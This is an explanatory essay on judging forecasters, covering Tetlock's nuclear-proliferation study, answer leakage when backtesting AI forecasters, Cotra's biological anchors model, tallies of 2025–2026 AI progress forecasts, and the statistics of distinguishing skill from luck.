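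In technology, the cost of a mass-produced component may follow a rule that specialists know, while the date of a scientific breakthrough may not. If Treisman is right, a person's record of good forecasts about component costs is little evidence that they can forecast breakthroughs.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny, with only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the data can't be used to distinguish someone who thought an event had a 4% chance from someone who thought it impossible. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, and they accept the criticism that this biased the study.

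The successes also come from very few events. Only three countries went nuclear, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, counted in both years' questions. The statistical tests compared 126 average scores, but these include the same countries at three forecast distances, and mostly in both years. The experts did better on this set of countries, but three cases are not much evidence about expertise in general.

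Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless extended their curves beyond 25 years. On this projection, nuclear experts forecasting a century ahead would still beat a forecaster who says 50% to everything, while forecasts about borders would be no better than that baseline after a little over 50 years. But the baseline is very weak for rare events. At 25 years, it scores 0.25 on the nuclear questions, while predicting "no change" scores 0.12 (lower is better).

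The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear experts put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. None were used by either deadline, so the experts scored better. But for the next deadlines, in 2047 and 2097, the experts said 29% and 40%, and the others said 30% and 42%. The two groups nearly agree about 2097, so even a grader who fully trusted the experts' record would learn almost nothing from it about that date.

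### Near misses and disputed rulings

A forecaster with a bad score may object that her prediction almost came true, or that the grader misread what happened. Tetlock and colleagues tested both objections by changing the outcomes and rescoring everyone.

They rescored the forecasts as if the judge had ruled the other way on disputed questions. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Counting it as a declared power by 1993 left the five-year scores at 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for the others. Counting the disputed border between China and India as changed made the 25-year border scores worse for both groups, from 0.15 to 0.17. Neither ruling affected the comparison between experts and others.

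For near misses, the researchers first had to decide which alternative histories were believable. They consulted colleagues about countries that might have gone nuclear and didn't, and also about countries that did and might not have. Only a nuclear-armed Iran seemed at least moderately plausible. The experts had given Iran 52% and the others 46%. Scoring these averages shows how much depends on one country:

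| Iran by 2022 | Experts' average forecast | Others' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No declared weapons (actual history) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Declared weapons | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The experts did slightly worse than the others on Iran but would have done better if Iran had tested a bomb, so their overall advantage would have grown a little. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the advantage would have shrunk but not disappeared. It would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2007. The experts had thought a war less likely than the others had, so their average score on the war questions would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73.

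Re-scoring forecasts against alternative histories is a good way to find out whether a ranking depends on a single lucky event. It is unreliable as an excuse for a forecaster's misses, because the person who picks the histories can pick ones that favor the forecaster. A futurist who wants credit for a technology that almost arrived on time should also accept a penalty for each of her successes that almost failed.

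### Testing an AI forecaster on the past

Waiting 25 years to find out whether a forecaster is accurate is rarely practical. Researchers can try to test an AI forecaster sooner by backtesting. They limit the system to information from before a past date, ask it about later events, and immediately score its answers against what happened. Backtesting doesn't work with people because they can't forget what has happened since that date.

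A language model asked to forecast a past event may simply repeat the outcome if the text it learned from describes it. Developers publish a cutoff date for this text, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is only a rough guide. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, would not describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though it might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

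A faint trace of the answer is enough to distort the score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth. If the pull covers a share $w$ of the distance, the Brier score falls by a share

$$w(2-w)$$

Suppose a forecaster without knowledge of the outcome would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. The forecast's squared error would be 0.36. If leaked knowledge of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

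Researchers usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it scores much higher on the earlier events, they suspect that its training data included the answers. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only events settled after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has more useful background about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern of scores as a leak.

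They prove that scores from one model, however many, can't establish how much it benefited from leaked answers. If a model scores 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its honest score, meaning the score it would have earned without seeing any answers, could be anything from 0.10 to 1. The researcher needs a comparison, such as an older model whose training ended before all the events. Suppose the newer model's score worsens from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, and the older model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The older model can't have seen any answers, so its decline of 0.03 is due to fading knowledge or harder questions. Subtracting that from the newer model's decline of 0.08 leaves an estimated leak of 0.05, which makes its honest score on the earlier events about 0.15.

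This comparison works only if knowledge fades at the same rate in both models. The alternative is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because leaked answers should stop abruptly there, while background knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie used such methods on current models and found one clear sign of a leak. They found no significant leak in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

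Many AI forecasters also search the web, so later information can leak in through the search results. Researchers typically set the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this setting on 393 old forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). With Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41%. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

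For instance, they asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024 and limited the search to pages from before November 2021. Google returned a missile database that its owners had first published in 2017 and kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a December 2023 launch. Filtering out pages with late update dates doesn't solve the problem, because some pages give the wrong date.

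On 93 questions whose answers a search had revealed, an AI model scored 0.24 (lower is better) both without web pages and with pages free of leaks. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect would be smaller. But leaks were more common for older dates, with later information appearing in about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for 2025. A backtest of long-range forecasting has to start many years ago, so it would have the most leaks.

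A page with no later information can still help a forecaster if a later search engine selected it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute. A search engine of the time would probably have ranked the institute lower.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose researchers in 2025 use an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. Questions written afterwards from news reports are often implausibly specific. One asked whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street,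 which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on no text from after 1913, with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one, with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. A researcher could ask the second model about 1955 and get a 25-year forecast that can be scored now.

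Levine and colleagues have made a start by measuring the probability their model assigns to short descriptions of historical events. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that the probabilities were lower for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This doesn't yet test forecasting. The model may assign a low probability to a description of an event from 1960 only because it contains a word, such as "transistor", that nobody used in 1930.

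Keeping later text out of a model's training data is also difficult. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie produced a sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Old text is scarce, so these models are much less capable than the best modern ones. If one of them forecasts badly, that may be because the model is weak rather than because the future was unpredictable.

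Models that couldn't have known an outcome are useful as baselines. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Models that couldn't have known the answer still reached an AUC of up to 64%, where guessing gives 50%, because they had general expectations about different periods. A modern model that scored 64% would therefore have shown no sign of remembering anything. Most modern models did better than the baseline models.

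A researcher can also backtest a simple formula, such as "the trend continues", by applying it only to the data available at the time. But whoever proposes the formula knows how history turned out, and may have tried several before finding one that fits. To judge whether the formula will keep working, the researcher needs some reason to think it reflects how the world works.

### Classifying and testing an argument

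A record also doesn't show how a forecaster reached her number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other puts survival at 90% and the chance of getting the bomb, if the regime survives, at 20%. Both arrive at 18% and get the same score, although at least one of them badly misunderstands North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues would like graders to distinguish people who were right for good reasons from those whose errors cancelled out, and people who were wrong despite sound reasons from those who were wrong about everything.

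For predictions about AI, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a way to examine the reasons before the outcome is known. They begin by sorting predictions into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If AI that matches people turns out to be inexpensive and simple to duplicate, it will put large numbers of people out of work |
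| Plans | Engineers can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it |
| Issues and statements about the whole field | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of knowledge |

They then ask what the prediction rests on. It may be a model of causes, as in physics, or a trend that someone extends without knowing its cause, such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It may also be a comparison with similar cases, which they call the outside view, a philosophical argument, or somebody's judgement, which they trust more from an expert. Most predictions mix several of these.

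The next step is to extract a claim that events could prove false, which often makes a bold argument more modest. The researcher Bruce Edmonds, for example, used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. A machine could still outperform every person in every situation that people ever face, so the argument doesn't rule out superhuman AI, although it seems to. When Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the argument does rule out, they found that it implied almost nothing about the future.

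Armstrong and colleagues then look for hidden assumptions, partly by imagining small changes to history. The economist Robin Hanson treated farming and industry as steps in a series of revolutions and used their timing to predict the next one. But if Europe had had little coal, industry might have come much later, and the series would have predicted a different date. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Hanson's model depends heavily on historical accidents. Moore's law seems more robust, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, although it may depend on a free market. The test relies on the user's understanding of history, and they present it as a new method that needs refining.

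One of the five cases is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten scientists work together for two months. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Under the scheme, the proposal is a plan supported mainly by expert judgement. Its checkable claim is that this group could make such an advance in one summer, though people could disagree about what counts as "significant". Its main unstated assumption is that clever people could solve such problems quickly, as they had solved many others in early computing.

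The Dartmouth prediction was very inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues still think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, because the people who made it knew more about computers than almost anyone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked AI research in the 1960s, had much weaker credentials but understood the field's difficulties far better. A reader in 1956 could have used the scheme to identify what the Dartmouth plan assumed, but would have had no good way to find out whether the assumption was true.

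### The biological anchors model

A quantitative argument is easier to check. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that compared AI with the human brain to estimate when AI would be able to transform the world. People usually treat the result as a forecast of AGI. The model combines trends with expert judgement and has three main steps.

The first is to estimate how many calculations it would take to train such an AI. In one version, Cotra began with the computing power of the brain and worked out that a comparable model would need about $10^{15}$ parameters. According to *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of the model, she then used past results to estimate that training it would take $H \times 10^{30}$ calculations. $H$ is larger if the AI has to learn from tasks whose results appear slowly. A slot machine player finds out in a second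 whether a choice was good, while a company founder may need ten years. Because nobody knew the right value of $H$, Cotra tried several. She also tried other "anchors", including one based on all the calculations in all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.

The second step is to estimate how fast the available computing power grows. This depends on how much companies spend, how quickly chips get cheaper, and how much better the training methods become. Better methods get the same result from fewer calculations, so researchers combine all three into a figure for "effective" computing power. The last step is to find when the supply meets the requirement. If $C$ is the computing power used today, $R$ is the amount required and effective computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

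$$T = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, since most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander mainly blames the model's estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. The model's estimates of spending and chip prices were close to what happened. But it assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the research group Epoch AI later put the figure at about 3. The model projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. Underestimating the improvement in methods accounts for about three-quarters of that gap, measured in doublings. Much of the rest came from companies running their training for longer, which the model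 left out.

A simplified example shows why this input mattered so much. Training GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, took about $10^{23}$ calculations. Suppose training AGI would take $10^{35}$, a trillion times as many.

| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Wait for a trillionfold increase | Wait if AGI needs ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 22 years | 23 years |
| 10.7 times | 12 years | 13 years |

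Critics in 2020 mostly attacked the strange biological comparisons, but a tenfold mistake in those comparisons changes the forecast by only a year or two, compared with ten years for the mistake about growth.

Cotra took her figure for how fast methods would improve mainly from a single study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to match a famous early program halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress, because a narrow task with a clear target might be easier to improve than general intelligence. Later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the old image task, while plenty of room for improvement remained at the frontier. Her estimate would have been too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged.

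### Whether one bad input is an excuse

Cotra's supporters can point out that she got the hard parts right. In 2020 many people doubted that AI would keep improving mainly through more computing power, but it did. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model and got 2030 as the date for AGI. Cotra had also told readers that she had done very little research on training methods and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Because she had set out every step, others could find the mistake and correct it without starting again.

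None of this improves the forecast's score. Someone who relied on the 2050s date will have planned badly if AGI arrives in 2030, whichever input was wrong. Almost any failed forecaster can say that just one assumption was wrong. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference, for example, could say they were wrong only about how hard the problems were.

The excuse is better if the forecaster's stated uncertainty allowed for the mistake. Cotra warned that her figure for training methods was shaky, but her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for inputs such as this one. She could have checked this simply by running the model with efficiency growing by a factor of 1.3, 1.7 and 3 a year. In the simplified calculation above,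 with the model's other assumptions unchanged, the wait would have been about 22, 18 and 13 years. That nine-year spread, from the least-researched input, would have been a good reason to research the input further or give early dates a higher probability.

Cotra therefore deserves more credit for the structure of her model than for the probabilities she drew from it. How much more depends on whether the structure is right. The corrected date matches what many forecasters believe in 2026, but this isn't evidence for the structure, because the outcome is still unknown and some of those forecasters have used the same kind of reasoning. Better evidence comes from parts of the argument that people can already check, such as the growth in spending and the link between computing power and ability. Alexander also admits that the anchors may have worked partly by luck, because the ones that were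 much too high roughly cancelled out the ones that were much too low.

The reasoning of Cotra's critics should be examined in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected her whole method and expected AGI well before the 2050s. He thought a new kind of AI would probably make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened and that the existing approach has improved faster than Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if the existing approach proved slow, researchers would look for another and probably find one before 2050. His conclusion therefore didn't depend on guessing which approach would lead to AGI. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the cause.

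The reverse could still happen with Cotra's forecast. The remaining steps to AGI might need something that computing power can't provide, and take until 2052. Her original forecast would then look very accurate, even though one of its main inputs was far off. The model with that input corrected would have missed by more than 20 years.

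## How much does a run of hits or misses prove?

By the autumn of 2026, enough short-range forecasts about AI could be checked that people had started counting hits and misses. One count showed errors in both directions, another showed that almost everyone had expected too little, and a third showed that most predictions had failed by expecting too much. All three can be right because they covered different predictions. How much a count proves also depends on how many separate tests it contains, usually far fewer than the number of questions.

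### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, a publication called the AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the year. It found most of its 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X, so they weren't typical of AI experts or of the public. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

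| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
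| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They expected SWE-bench scores to rise by 16 points, but scores rose by only nine. Some had argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on this test. Epoch AI thought the argument was sound and couldn't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

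The largest miss was about revenue. The survey had given an outdated starting value, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. From the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, that would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time.

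Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. In Epoch AI's figures for all seven questions in the table, about 702 of 906 ranges contained it, or 77%. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, even though 77% is close to 80%, because the 906 ranges are about just seven numbers. The share of ranges that contained the answer was 58% for revenue and 87% for SWE-bench, and one more surprise like the one about revenue would have made the whole group look overconfident. The seven numbers also provide fewer than seven independent tests, because five of them measure the abilities of the same few models.

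Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than those who expected them later. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, so the results for 2025 don't favour either side of the argument about 2030.

### Benjamin Todd's tally

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy.

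| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
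| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found company leaders a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The outcomes of three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

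He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent burst of progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

"Almost everyone" is too strong for FrontierMath. The AI Digest's participants forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were right. Months later, Todd forecast 32% for a date a year further off, and he was still more optimistic than most of the expert panel. The participants and the panel had much the same public evidence, so their forecasts probably differed because of who had joined each group.

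The tally is also biased towards people who expected fast change, as early counts usually are, because Todd published it before the forecasts for the end of 2026 were due. He noticed this about one of his own numbers, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may yet turn out too optimistic.

### The same period with the opposite verdict

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had come due by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The failures included Amodei's forecast about AI-written code and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

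These results don't contradict Todd's. People usually get attention for a prediction by saying that something dramatic will happen soon, so a list of well-publicised predictions will include many that overestimated how much would happen. Expert panels, by contrast, give numbers for whatever the organisers ask about, including things that wouldn't make headlines.

The subject of a forecast matters as much as who made it. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly right, but he still sees little evidence for the prediction that it would transform the world. Todd's tally supports this distinction. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus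 approvingly quotes a claim that people who warn of AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". But much of that complaint is about how they expected politicians to behave, which can't be judged from a FrontierMath score.

### Forecasts of a famous proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, OpenAI used 10,000 agents. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Few forecasters had expected anything like this so soon:

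| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind |
| The expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium Problem or gives substantial help |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% chance during 2026 |

The panel's 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score would have been the same if the proof had come in 2039. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year, so the panel was probably about as surprised by the date as the forecasters who said 5%. Only a score that accounts for dates would show this.

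Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. Its wording is stricter, requiring that the AI be "operating independently" and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof, which can take a long time. Two mathematicians who had spent about a year on the problem allege that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to finish first, so somebody may have to rule on whether the AI worked independently.

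### Four surprises or one?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best place to see how much the count of separate tests matters, because it recorded what two groups thought of the same four AI results. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows how strongly it favours the experts. The ratios are 2.3 for the MATH test, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, we could multiply them:

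$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible would now be more than 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better.

But the results weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, and everyone had made their forecasts in 2022, before they could learn from the earlier surprises. Suppose there was only one question, whether progress would be fast, and each group's answer was its average probability. The experts gave 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to one, and our observer would be about 72% sure.

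The right figure is somewhere in between. If the four results amount to two independent tests, it is about eight to one. That is still respectable evidence that the experts forecast language models better than the superforecasters did over three years. It doesn't show that they are better at forecasting technology in general, and they did worse on hydrogen and carbon removal.

Paleka and colleagues describe how the same problem can distort a forecasting contest. Many questions about American policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who assumed one winner and answered every question on that basis had about an even chance of an excellent score. A forecaster who gave honest probabilities had to average over both outcomes and would finish in the middle. Anyone who looked only at the top scores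 would therefore mistake one lucky guess for dozens of good forecasts.

One proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date and questions, so that no single event can affect more than one period. For AI, this means asking people to forecast again each year, after they have seen the last year's results.

### Bad luck or a bad method?

Forecasters, including AI systems, have repeatedly underestimated AI since 2022. In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten described two explanations for this, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

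One possible explanation for a run of misses is bad luck. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should still happen 5% of the time, and because all AI abilities rise together, several misses may amount to one large miss. On this view, forecasters should keep their methods and expect their errors to return to normal, which doesn't require AI progress to slow down.

The other possibility is that the usual forecasting method fails in AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present case, and they usually do better than people who reason from one big idea. In AI, though, the big idea that more computing power produces more capable models may have been a better guide than history.

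These explanations lead to different predictions about forecasters who have already seen the earlier surprises. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to say in advance which way she will be wrong. If she knows that her forecasts tend to be too low, she should raise them until they no longer do. Suppose each new year's forecasts have a 50% chance of being too low overall if the earlier misses were bad luck, and an 85% chance if the method is bad. One more year of underestimates would favour the bad-method explanation by 1.7 to one, and three such years in a row would favour it by about five to one.

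Forecasts from three starting dates have already missed in the same direction, which is hard to describe as a single accident. The 2022 tournament underestimated results on the tests that came due by 2025, the 2025 panel underestimated results on FrontierMath and in programming, and the forecasters of summer 2026 gave a 5% chance to a proof that OpenAI announced within months. However, the AI Digest's participants made errors in both directions, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025.

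The bad-method explanation therefore looks somewhat more plausible for forecasts of what AI can do and less plausible for forecasts about the economy, where people who expected little change have been right so far. If so, forecasters can't fix the problem by raising every estimate. When Astral Codex Ten suggested telling AI forecasting systems to assume fast progress, the institute's researchers replied that the systems just raise their estimates for everything about AI, without working out the consequences of fast progress.

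### How many questions it takes

Suppose that every event in a contest has a 50% chance of happening. Ann says 50% each time, and Bob is always ten points off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On average, Bob's Brier score is worse by only 0.01. On any one question, however, he will either beat Ann by 0.09 or lose to her by 0.11. A grader needs many questions before this small average difference stands out. If events have probability $q$ and Bob's errors are of size $d$, then for the expected difference to be twice its standard error the number of independent questions must be

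$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

This gives 100 questions for errors of 20 points, 400 for errors of 10 points, and 1,600 for errors of 5 points. Even with that many questions, the usual statistical test would detect the difference only about half the time.

Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. It compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others who make random errors. Over 50 questions, a forecaster whose errors average 6.5 points beats the perfect one about 24% of the time. One reader asked whether such small differences matter if 100 questions can't reveal them. They matter to anyone who will rely on the winner for hundreds of decisions, but much less to someone who needs advice once.

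These figures assume independent questions. If the differences in score on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.1, then 100 questions contain only as much information as about nine independent ones:

$$\frac{100}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 9$$

Questions about AI are probably more closely related than that.

Winning is even weaker evidence of skill when a contest has many entrants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. A contestant whose errors were five points smaller than another's usually outscored that contestant about three times in four. Yet the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

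The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones gave scattered answers, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err in the right direction on most questions. If every event had a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster would score exactly 25 in total (lower is better). Someone who randomly said 40% or 60% would score 26 on average but still beat the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

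Aldous admits the result depends on his assumptions. When he made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, they won more often. Real contestants also read the same news and make similar mistakes, so their answers differ less. Superforecasters earned that label by doing well on hundreds of questions two years in a row, which is much harder to do by luck than winning once.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One win among hundreds of entrants is weak evidence that this system is the best. But AI systems also came second and fifth, and they had matched superforecasters on a separate set of questions by July. The evidence that AI systems forecast as well as leading humans is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

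A forecaster's rank can vary widely between small sets of questions. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, one participant in Good Judgment Open reports ranking anywhere from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile. The best result came from a set of about a dozen questions. On many of them, the participant had said roughly 20% while the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. If there had been twelve such events, each with a true probability of 20%, the chance of none happening would have been only 7%.

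### Famous for being right once

Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He may be very skilled, but the size of his winnings doesn't prove it. At fair odds, a gambler who keeps staking everything has about one chance in 55,000 of multiplying his money that much. If a million people tried, about 18 would succeed by luck, and we would read only about them.

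Correctly predicting an extreme outcome can even be a sign of poor forecasting ability. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang show this with a mathematical model and support it with two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions* quotes Fang as saying that people in the survey who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

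According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch often do. In a hypothetical group of 100 economists, 80 are careful and 20 are reckless. A careful economist has a 10% chance of predicting a crash in a year when one happens, and a reckless one predicts a crash every other year. When a crash comes, about eight careful economists and ten reckless ones will have predicted it. More than half of the economists who were right will therefore be reckless, though only a fifth of the group is.

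According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Marcus called the July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right on this question, and because the two disagreed so sharply, the result is strong evidence for his view over Marcus's. To know whether Schmidt is a good forecaster, though, we would have to count all his other predictions, including those that didn't come true.

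Denrell and Fang's argument depends on extreme outcomes being rare. It therefore applies better to an economist who predicted one crash than to someone who has predicted unusually fast AI progress every year since 2022 and was right each time about different things. The test for the AI forecaster is whether her forecasts stay accurate in a year when progress is slow.

### The forecaster's dilemma

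An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, although Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate a general problem with checking forecasts only after something extreme has happened, as the public usually does. A forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best on those occasions.

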